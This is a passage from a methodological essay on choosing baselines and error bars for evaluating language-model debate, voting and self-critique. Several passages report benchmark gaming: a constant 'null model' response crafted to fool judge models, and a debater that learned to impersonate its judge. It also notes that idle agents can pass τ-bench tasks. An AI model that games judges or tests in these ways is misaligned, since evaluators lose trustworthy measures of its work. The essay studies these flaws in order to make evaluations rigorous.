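All the judges had read a debate before the discussion. Judges who discussed did no better than a single judge, and requiring them to agree made the result worse. Judges in the minority were much more likely to give in than judges in the majority, whichever side was right.

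Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in a panel of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The best single model under the same kind of instructions was GPT-4o, at 60.9%, so the mixed panel seems to have beaten its best member by about three points.

The discussion may not have caused any of that lead. The mixed judges also had demographic personas, and they started at 61.3% before reading anything, while single models without personas started between 50% and 54%. The personas probably weakened the false beliefs planted in the judges. Carro and colleagues didn't test a vote among different models without discussion, a baseline that would separate the benefit of mixing models from the benefit of discussion. All these panels were also given false beliefs. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored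 92.9% before any debate.

### Panels that score a text

Panels of models can also grade writing, with people's opinions as the standard. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had copies of a model discuss which of two chatbot answers was better, and compared the verdicts with people's on 80 questions. Agreement rose from 53.8% for a single ChatGPT judge to 60.0% for a panel. For GPT-4 it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, a difference of two questions.

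Chan and colleagues gave the panel members different roles, such as critic or scientist. When every member had the same role, the discussion no longer improved on a single judge, so the different roles seem to have been necessary for the gain. But separate judges could play those different roles and vote without talking, so a single judge is a weak baseline for the claim that discussion helps.

To see what the stronger baselines control for, suppose that a judge's score for a text contains a constant bias b and random noise with variance s². Averaging k scores from the same judge leaves an expected squared error of

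b² + s²/k

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces the noise but not the bias. If k different judges have independent biases of the same typical size, averaging their scores gives an expected squared error of (b² + s²)/k, where b² is the typical squared bias and s² is the noise variance. With b² and s² both equal to 1, the expected squared error is 2 for one score, 1.2 for the average of five scores from one judge, and 0.4 for the average of five different judges. Real models share some of their biases, so the last figure is optimistic. A panel that discusses its scores has to beat the average of the same judges' separate scores before any improvement can be credited to the discussion.

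In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues (2024) pooled the verdicts of smaller models from different families, without any discussion between the models. They report that the pool outperformed a single large judge and cost less than a seventh as much. By contrast, according to Carro and colleagues, Kaushal and Singh (2025) found that their best single-model baseline far outperformed the best deliberation method they tried.

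Discussion may change too few answers to matter. Qian had two or three models debate 50 opinion questions and compared each member's first choice with its last. The choice was the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, even when the models came from different families. These questions had no right answers, so the result is not evidence about accuracy. But if members of a grading panel changed their choices as rarely, a vote on their first opinions would usually give the same verdict as the full discussion, with much less computation.

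## When a trivial comparison is the informative one

Most of the debates and critiques described so far would beat a trivial baseline, such as guessing or doing nothing. That result would usually prove little, because nobody expected the baseline to do well.

A trivial baseline is still the right comparison in three situations. It may have a real chance of winning. It may be a check on the test, since a test that rewards guessing or silence can't be measuring skill. Or the claim may be only that the method has some effect, which calls for a comparison with doing nothing. For example, the unaided judge in the hidden-text debates showed that the judge model probably didn't remember the stories, and the empty failure notice in code repair showed how much the test output added beyond the fact that the code had failed.

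### A debate that scored below guessing

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed a hidden-profile task, a kind of problem in which agents have to share what they know. Psychologists have used such tasks to study human groups since the 1980s. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. All five see the same four criteria, which favour a wrong candidate, the decoy. Six other criteria favour the right candidate, but each copy sees only two of them. A copy that relies only on what it sees will tend to pick the decoy, while a group that pools its information should find the right candidate.

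| Condition, on 200 questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with partial views | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of five with partial views | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 with partial views | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | none |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One answer with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

The plan was to compare debate with a sampling curve fitted to votes of up to five agents who had the same partial views. The curve gave 10.9% accuracy, which put debate ahead by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 12.2. This lead is weaker evidence that communication helped than it looks, because accuracy fell as the vote grew and the size of the lead depends on how the curve handles that drop. A curve that never drops gives 14.8%, and debate's remaining lead of about 3.5 points could be due to chance.

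Matching the budget makes the comparison more misleading. The vote of 30 used nearly as many tokens as the debate and lost to it by 17.2 points. Adding votes makes a group more likely to choose its most common answer, which here was the decoy. In exploratory logs, 78.7% of first answers were the decoy. If five independent voters each pick it that often, it wins an outright majority about 93% of the time. The vote therefore had almost no chance on this task, however many answers it used.

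Random guessing would get about 50 of the 200 questions right, compared with about 36 for the debate. The shortfall is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Any improvement the debate made over the vote was not enough to make the group able to solve the problem.

The debaters may still have learned something from one another. Agents who start out misled will score below chance, and a debate that raises their score from 7.7% to 18.2% may have helped a few groups combine their clues. The condition with irrelevant messages, a placebo like the one used on exam questions, tests this explanation. Agents in that condition scored 6.5 points higher than those in the real debate, about the same as guessing.

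The exploratory logs suggest why. When an agent and all four of its peers had named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time after irrelevant messages. The real messages seem to have reinforced a shared mistake. After the irrelevant ones, agents often dropped the decoy, and their new answers were right about as often as random ones. A debate can therefore beat a vote that favors a wrong answer just by getting agents to change their answers, with no useful exchange of evidence.

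The placebo has two faults as a control. It used 48% more tokens than the real debate, so its agents had more computation as well as different messages. The same four candidate names also appeared in every question, so a message about another question could still steer an agent towards a particular candidate. Under the directional rule, a loss to a baseline that used more tokens is inconclusive, so the 6.5 points can't be used to measure the harm done by real arguments. The loss to guessing doesn't have this problem, because guessing uses no tokens.

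The last row of the table shows that the test itself works. Given all ten criteria, one copy of the same model answered 92.5% of the questions correctly with 777 tokens. Without that result, the debate's low score might only mean that the questions were too hard or the scoring program was broken. One answer with all the evidence isn't a fair rival for debaters with partial views, but it is a useful upper reference point. The share of the gap recovered, the measure used for hidden-text debates, then depends on the lower one:

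voting curve as the floor: (18.2 − 10.9) / (92.5 − 10.9) = 9%

guessing as the floor: (18.2 − 25.0) / (92.5 − 25.0) = −10%

Every debater mentioned all of its private criteria on only 6.0% of the questions. A second small model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did even worse in an exploratory run of 50 questions, scoring 0% with split evidence and 100% with all the evidence. Stronger models may share their clues more fully. In another exploratory test, on 80 Python problems with split evidence, debate beat the placebo by 8.7 points, but the interval of −1.3 to 18.8 includes no difference.

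### Constant answers and idle agents

A trivial baseline that scores well can reveal a fault in the test. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench are benchmarks in which a judge model grades other models' responses to instructions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same response to every instruction. The null model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, even after correction for length, and it scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

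A response that ignores the question can't answer every question well, so these scores must reflect a weakness in the judges. But the researchers wrote the constant response to cheat, so the result shows that someone could fool the judges without showing that ordinary models' scores were wrong by a similar amount. An ordinary fixed reply, such as a polite refusal, would be a better guide to the lowest score an honest model could get. The response written to cheat is more relevant to debate training, which rewards a model for finding text that wins whatever the question is. The lone solver described earlier found something similar when it learned to impersonate its judge.

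Doing nothing can also earn a good score. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that deal with simulated customers, for example by changing their flights. A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. This check is easy to run and usually sensible, but some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should refuse these requests, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never responds also ends with the database in the correct state.

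In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent could pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks by doing nothing. An idle agent therefore scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

This makes the GPT-4o score very hard to interpret. If all of the agent's successes were on possible tasks, it completed 35 out of every 62 of them, or 56%. If all were on impossible tasks, it completed none of the possible ones. Subtracting the idle agent's 38% wouldn't help, because an agent can fail an impossible task by making a change it should have refused. The idle agent's score reveals the need for separate scores on possible and impossible tasks, which would solve the problem.

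At least seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed were published without results for a trivial agent. They themselves repaired another benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. Its grading program gave credit for one kind of attack whenever a "sleep" command appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. Their corrections removed about 33 percentage points of unearned credit. It is unclear whether the maintainers of τ-bench or the three benchmarks with model judges have made similar repairs.

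Evaluations of debate need the same check. A score of 0.80 at detecting mistakes is not a success if one could score 0.83 by flagging every response.

### Asking again without an argument

Models sometimes change their answers when someone simply repeats the question, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that a debate is working, though people often take it as a sign that it is. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change their answers without a debate. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The study then used 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed, for a total of 5,200 first answers. Each copy answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer. In one call it was given only an instruction to reconsider, in another it saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw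 their answers and reasoning.

| | Answers that changed | Accuracy of individual copies |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| With peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| With peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Half of the answers changed in the full debate, but more than a third changed with no peers. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points between the first answer and the full debate, and 5.3 of those points came from reconsidering without peers. The peers' answers added 2.3 points, and their reasoning added 1.4.

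The peers did have some influence. In 3,277 cases a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, and in 960 of these (29.3%) it switched to a peer's answer when it saw one. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another.

The 29.3% probably overestimates the peers' influence, because a copy that keeps its answer once might still change it on another attempt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three identical calls disagreed in 22.4% of pairs. Also, 581 answers changed when the copy was alone but not when it saw its peers' answers, perhaps because a peer supported the original answer or by chance. The difference between the overall rates of change, 9.9 points, is a more cautious estimate. A second call without peers would show how many of the 960 would have switched anyway.

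The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. Models differ even more. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies disagreed, the rate of change without peers ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. An experimenter therefore has to measure this baseline with the same model and wording as the debate, rather than reuse a figure from another experiment.

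### Replacing the argument with filler

A model that reconsiders alone also has less to read than a debater. Qian controlled for this when testing whether arguments weaken a model's commitment to its own position. Pairs of models debated opinion questions, and just before a model replied, it received one of two inputs that differed only in the last message. That message was either the peer's actual argument or a neutral sentence about procedure, repeated until it was roughly as long as the argument. The model then rated its own earlier statement on a seven-step scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Qian averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, to get a score between 1 and 7.

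| Average rating of its own earlier position | After filler | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, both sides agreeing strongly | 6.84 | 6.86 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, both sides partly disagreeing | 6.74 | 5.81 |
| Inkling, both sides agreeing strongly | 6.99 | 6.98 |
| Inkling, both sides partly disagreeing | 6.97 | 6.84 |

An opposing argument lowered Qwen's rating by almost a full step, while Inkling's hardly moved. Length can't explain Qwen's drop, because the filler was about as long, and an agreeing argument had no such effect. The rows with disagreement include only 29 and 36 comparisons, but the difference between the models is large. After any kind of opposition, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's stayed at the top in 44 of 52.

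Opposition did not make either model much more likely to change its choice. The probability of the option it already held rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling. In a further experiment, Qian privately instructed one model to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other model changed its choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. So the arguments mostly affected how fully a model endorsed its earlier statement and seldom changed its answer.

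Filler is a suitable baseline for the claim that an argument does something. It can't show that good arguments do more than bad ones, because any relevant objection might have the same effect. Hao and colleagues came closer to testing this by having one peer present the same wrong answer in four ways:

| Share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
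| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| Answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% |
| Answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% |

These rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary debate, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead. The four messages also differed in length. Still, specific reasoning persuaded both models more often than general text did, and all of that reasoning was wrong. So an experiment could find that argument has a large effect, compared with filler or with asking again, even if the debate made the answers worse.

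### A win that everyone expected

A trivial baseline becomes misleading when nobody thinks it could win and someone then presents the victory as evidence for a particular mechanism. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that exchanging arguments improves answers or that it doesn't. If it does, a debate will beat a single answer in, say, 95% of experiments. If it doesn't, the extra attempts alone might still give debate the win in 85%. After seeing such a win, the probability that the arguments helped should be

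0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 0.53

A probability of 0.53 is barely above the reader's initial 0.50. A loss would have been more informative, but few people expected one.

The experiment by Hao and colleagues shows how this can happen with real scores. Over all 4,900 questions, a single answer was right 75.13% of the time, and a vote after the full debate was right 77.35% of the time. A report with only these two numbers could have credited the debaters' arguments with a gain of 2.2 points. A vote on the five first answers scored 76.22%, however, and a vote after each copy had reconsidered alone scored 77.35%, exactly the same as the debate. The gain therefore splits into

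more answers (+1.1) + reconsidering (+1.1) + peers' answers and reasoning (0.0) = +2.2

The full debate got 107 group answers right that were wrong when the models reconsidered alone, and it got another 107 wrong that were right when they reconsidered alone. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so the peers improved accuracy by a small amount at most. The debate also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone and about ten times as many as a single answer. These results come from one round of debate among copies of one model, and a debate among different models or over more rounds might do better.

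## Choosing the baseline from the claim

The single-answer baseline in Hao and colleagues' experiment lacked more than the debaters' arguments, so comparing debate with it was a poor test of those arguments. Many of the earlier comparisons had the same weakness.

In peer debate and self-repair, the baseline also lacked extra attempts. In the hidden-text debates it lacked quoted evidence, in consultancy an opposing case, and in human–AI teams a stronger member. No single baseline would have fixed all these comparisons, because the experimenters wanted to make different claims.

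### Matching baselines to claims

| Claim | Baseline | What to hold fixed | What a win would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is useful | Whatever people would use instead, including cheap options such as a vote | Questions and scoring | The whole package is more accurate, at a stated cost |
| Talking helps | The same models revising without one another's messages | Models, first answers, instructions, number of revisions, tools | Messages from other models improved the answers |
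| Critique content helps | The same answer with an uninformative critique | Model, number of attempts, length of the critique, rule for stopping | The information in the critique improved the revision |
| Opposition helps | One adviser that chooses which answer to defend | Judge, amount of text, amount of quoted evidence | The judge gained from hearing an opponent |
| Rebuttal helps | A case from each side, with no replies | Judge, debaters' training, amount of text and evidence | The replies improved the verdict |
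| The team adds something | The best member working alone | Questions, tools, time per question | The members did better together than any of them did alone |

Several of these baselines already exist. Double consultancy and the opening-only debate in Elasky and colleagues' ladder suit a claim about rebuttal. Verma's retry conditions include an uninformative notice, which suits a claim about critique content. Verma's general rule is that anything added to a prompt needs a control that uses as much compute but carries no information.

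Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, distinguish a system's overall performance from the effect of one mechanism within it. They tested customer-service agents that could receive warnings from a shared record of failed actions. On the first attempt at a task the record was empty, so it could not affect the result. The overall success rate is the right measure for deciding whether to deploy the system, but to assess whether sharing helped, they define a separate rate that counts only attempts made when the record had something in it.

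A debate experiment could do the same. Suppose discussion matters only when the debaters' first answers differ, which happens on 20% of questions, and that it adds ten points of accuracy there. The average over all questions then rises by only two points. But the experimenter has to select those questions by something that happens before the discussion, such as disagreement among the first answers, because selecting questions on which discussion changed the outcome would build the result into the selection. Measuring only the selected questions also leaves fewer cases. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's comparisons, one set-up succeeded where the other failed on only 8 to 17 tasks.

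Readers of a finished paper have to work in the other direction, from the evidence to the claims it supports. Under a rule in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's guide to doing this, nobody can conclude that a method saves a resource if the paper doesn't report that resource.

### From the claim to the experiment

An experimenter can get from a claim to a baseline in six steps, several of which come from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's protocol.

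1. State the mechanism as something one could remove. "Debate helps" is too vague for this, while "reading another model's reasoning helps" says exactly what to take out.
2. Build the closest condition without it, and share as much as possible between the two. When Mirzaei compared a model's choice among eight answers with a count of the same eight, only the last step could make a difference.
3. Declare the matched resource before seeing any results, with the directional rule deciding which side may have more of it. Then check that the limit affects both sides. Verma found and fixed a token limit that was cutting off one condition and not another, so that the gap in scores partly measured which condition fitted the budget.
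4. Tune both conditions equally.
5. Add one trivial condition, such as guessing or silence, and one in which the model or judge has all the information.
6. Report the cost of both conditions, including the cost of designs that the experimenter tried and dropped. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reporting card asks for a blank wherever someone didn't measure a resource, instead of an estimate.

Tuning needs the most care because someone who develops a debate method will usually try many prompts, numbers of rounds and ways of combining answers, but may run the baseline only once with a standard prompt. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated such a search over twenty designs with no real advantage, an analysis that ignored the search found a gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% for one that kept choosing a design separate from testing it.

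One fair approach is to fix every setting in advance, as Mirzaei did, because choosing the settings that score best on the test questions uses the answer key. However, fixing settings in advance can leave every method below its best. The alternative is to try the same number of versions of each condition on practice questions, then test the best version of each once on new questions. The baseline's prompt should be tuned as carefully as the debate's. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, simpler instructions for the judge halved debate's lead over consultancy, almost entirely by improving the consultancy score.

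It also helps to run the whole comparison on a case where there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, adapted from earlier work by Kaplan, in which both sides are samples from the same model. Any difference the analysis reports is then due to chance or a fault in the analysis.

Counting input tokens as well as output tokens can change the size of a result. Mirzaei matched methods on the tokens they generated and found that Best-of-N, where the model picks the answer it judges best, scored 7.7 points below a vote with the smallest model on GSM8K. But the model had to reread all eight answers before choosing, so Best-of-N used at least 1.25 input tokens per output token, while the vote used at most 0.37. When Mirzaei counted both kinds of token, the gap grew to 9.1 points.

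### A nine-point gain taken apart

In the opening section's hypothetical experiment, debate scored 71%, nine points above a single answer. Suppose the experimenters add four baselines between the two. The vote and every condition after it start from the same three initial answers.

| Condition | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Debate's lead over this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 62% | – | 9 |
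| One answer, with the debate's instructions | 63% | 1 | 8 |
| Vote of three | 67% | 4 | 4 |
| Vote after each copy revises alone | 68% | 1 | 3 |
| Vote after copies see one another's answers | 69.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Full debate, with answers and reasoning | 71% | 1.5 | – |

Of the nine points, better instructions explain one, extra samples explain four, and a second look explains one. The other three come from discussion, and half of those come from knowing what the others answered. That leaves 1.5 points for the others' reasoning, which is what most people mean when they say that argument helps. Some of that could come from having more text to read, which a placebo would test.

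The gains add up to nine by construction, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that such a sum doesn't prove what caused them. The shares can depend on the order of the rows. Suppose a vote of three with the ordinary instructions scores 66.8%. If the experimenters add voting first, it contributes 4.8 points and the better instructions contribute only 0.2. The total is still five points, but the instructions now look almost worthless. When two parts overlap like this, it's better to test all the combinations than to argue about which one caused the gain.

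The table also omits a vote among separate answers. By the earlier accounting, a debate of this size uses as many tokens as 9.6 separate answers, so a vote of nine would use slightly fewer. Suppose that vote scores 72%. Exchanging messages still improves the answers by three points over revising alone, but voting is a better use of the tokens. An evaluator who ran only the revise-alone baseline would miss that voting does better with fewer tokens. If the vote of nine were the only baseline, they might wrongly conclude that the messages had no effect.

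### How sure a five-point lead is

Gains of one or two points are hard to measure, and even a five-point lead can be inconclusive. In another invented example, a debate and its baseline answer the same 200 questions. Both are right on 110, both are wrong on 40, only the debate is right on 30, and only the baseline is right on 20, so the debate scores 70% and the baseline 65%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each question. Here the difference is +1 when only the debate is right, −1 when only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average and its standard error are

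difference = (30 − 20) / 200 = 0.05

variance = (30 + 20) / 200 − 0.05² = 0.2475

standard error = √(0.2475 / 200) = 0.035

The 95% interval is 5 points plus or minus 1.96 × 3.5, or roughly −2 to +12. It includes a substantial gain, no gain and a small loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the debate is better. McNemar's test, which Verma used for code repair, leaves out the 150 questions on which the methods did equally well. If the other 50 were decided by coin tosses, they would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five.

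If we treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, the standard error would be 4.7 points. The paired standard error is smaller because some questions are hard for both methods, and that shared difficulty cancels out when we subtract one method's score from the other's on each question.

The average scores alone don't determine the uncertainty in the difference between them. If only the debate were right on 12 of 200 questions and only the baseline on 2, the scores could still be 70% and 65%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 1.4 to 8.6 points and exclude zero. Researchers should therefore publish the number of questions that each side alone got right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a rough estimate for when these counts are missing. Across many pairs of models, it found that the variance of the paired difference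 was close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For 70% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. It will probably be smaller when the two conditions share their first answers.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found almost the same numbers with real agents. They compared two versions of their system on first attempts, when the shared record was still empty and so the versions were equivalent. Over 200 pairs of attempts, one version alone succeeded 34 times and the other alone 24 times, a five-point lead with an interval of −2 to +12. In one run of 100 tasks, another pair of equivalent versions differed by 18 points, which was statistically significant even after a correction for multiple tests. In the second run, the difference between the same two versions was −3 points. Seven of the ten recent multi-agent designs they looked at had reported gains smaller than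 the differences they saw between equivalent versions. They caution that the amount of noise depends on the model and task, so this doesn't show that those seven gains are false.

If the two methods still disagreed on a quarter of the questions in a larger experiment, it would need about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference. Detecting a true difference of 1.5 points, the amount the debaters' reasoning contributed in the invented study, would take about 8,700 questions, or 3,500 if the conditions disagreed on only a tenth of them. An experiment with 200 questions is too small to divide a nine-point gain as finely as that table does.

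Wang distinguishes between noise due to the choice of test questions and noise due to a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second kind, but Wang found that it was usually the larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy has to lead by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers that to about 8 points, and combining pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

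In the hidden-text experiments, several questions can come from one story. If a debater misreads the story, it may get all of them wrong, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error three times as large on one reading test.

An inconclusive result also doesn't show that two methods are equal. To claim that, experimenters have to decide before they start how large a difference they would consider negligible, say up to two points either way, and then find that the whole interval lies within that range. The interval from −2 to +12 doesn't meet this standard, because it extends well above +2.

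### Objections to strict baselines

A majority vote needs answers that can be counted, so critics may object that this approach fails for essays, plans and reports. Mirzaei partly agrees, because without a vote the practical alternative to self-critique may be as weak as picking one draft at random, and self-critique may well beat that. But a stronger baseline is to have a program pick the draft most similar to the others, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's software includes a baseline of this kind. Another is the combined draft described in the opening section, although it already counts as communication by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's definitions, because one call reads what other calls wrote. A debate that beats the combined draft therefore shows that further discussion was useful, but not whether any communication was needed.

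Matching tokens ignores elapsed time, which matters to anyone waiting for an answer. Matching time instead would help voting when it is compared with debate, as the earlier table of budgets showed, but it would help debate when the baseline is a single model that thinks for longer. If three debaters each write 600 tokens per round for two rounds, the user waits only as long as it takes to write 1,200 tokens, because the debaters write in parallel. A single call that writes the same total of 3,600 tokens takes roughly three times as long, ignoring reading time. Anyone making a claim about speed should match time, and anyone who hasn't decided which matters can report both comparisons.

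Nobody can test every simple method, so there may always be a better baseline than the ones tested. This weakens positive results much more than negative ones. In the invented study, the vote of nine used no more tokens than the debate and scored one point more. The best possible simple method must score at least as much as that vote, so the debate trails it by at least one point, apart from sampling error. If the debate had won, an untested method might still have beaten it, so it makes sense to name the baselines when claiming a win. An experiment can show that debate beat a vote and a longer single answer at a given budget, but not that it beats anything a single model can do.

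A baseline can also be too strong for the claim if it contains the mechanism it should leave out. One check is whether the baseline's score would also rise if the claim were true. By this test, double consultancy is too strong for the claim that judges benefit from hearing both sides, as is a single model that plays both proposer and critic for the claim that criticism helps.

Over-controlling is harder to notice when the experimenter holds fixed something the mechanism works through. Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story scores 70% with quotations picked by a search program, 79% with quotations chosen by two debaters, and 80% with the full debate. Comparing the debate with its own quotations suggests that debating adds one point. But the debaters may have chosen better quotations because each had an opponent to answer. If so, the contest added ten points, and the comparison missed nine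 of them because both judges saw the same quotations. The comparison is right for testing whether arguments persuade the judge of the truth, but not whether competition brings out the evidence.

Finally, a practitioner may care only whether the package works. That is a good reason to skip the placebo, but the alternatives still matter, because one of them might do the same job with less compute. Take 1,000 questions at the invented accuracies, and let one unit be the compute needed for one separate answer. Moving from one answer to a vote of three, with the debate's instructions, yields 50 more right answers for 2,000 extra units, or 40 units each. Moving from that vote to the debate yields another 40 right answers for 6,600 extra units, or 165 each. Moving instead to a vote of nine yields another 50 at 120 units each. A company that compared the debate only with its current single answer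 would see 90 more right answers at about 96 units each. It might accept that and never learn that the vote of three would have given it 50 of those 90 for less than a quarter of the extra compute.
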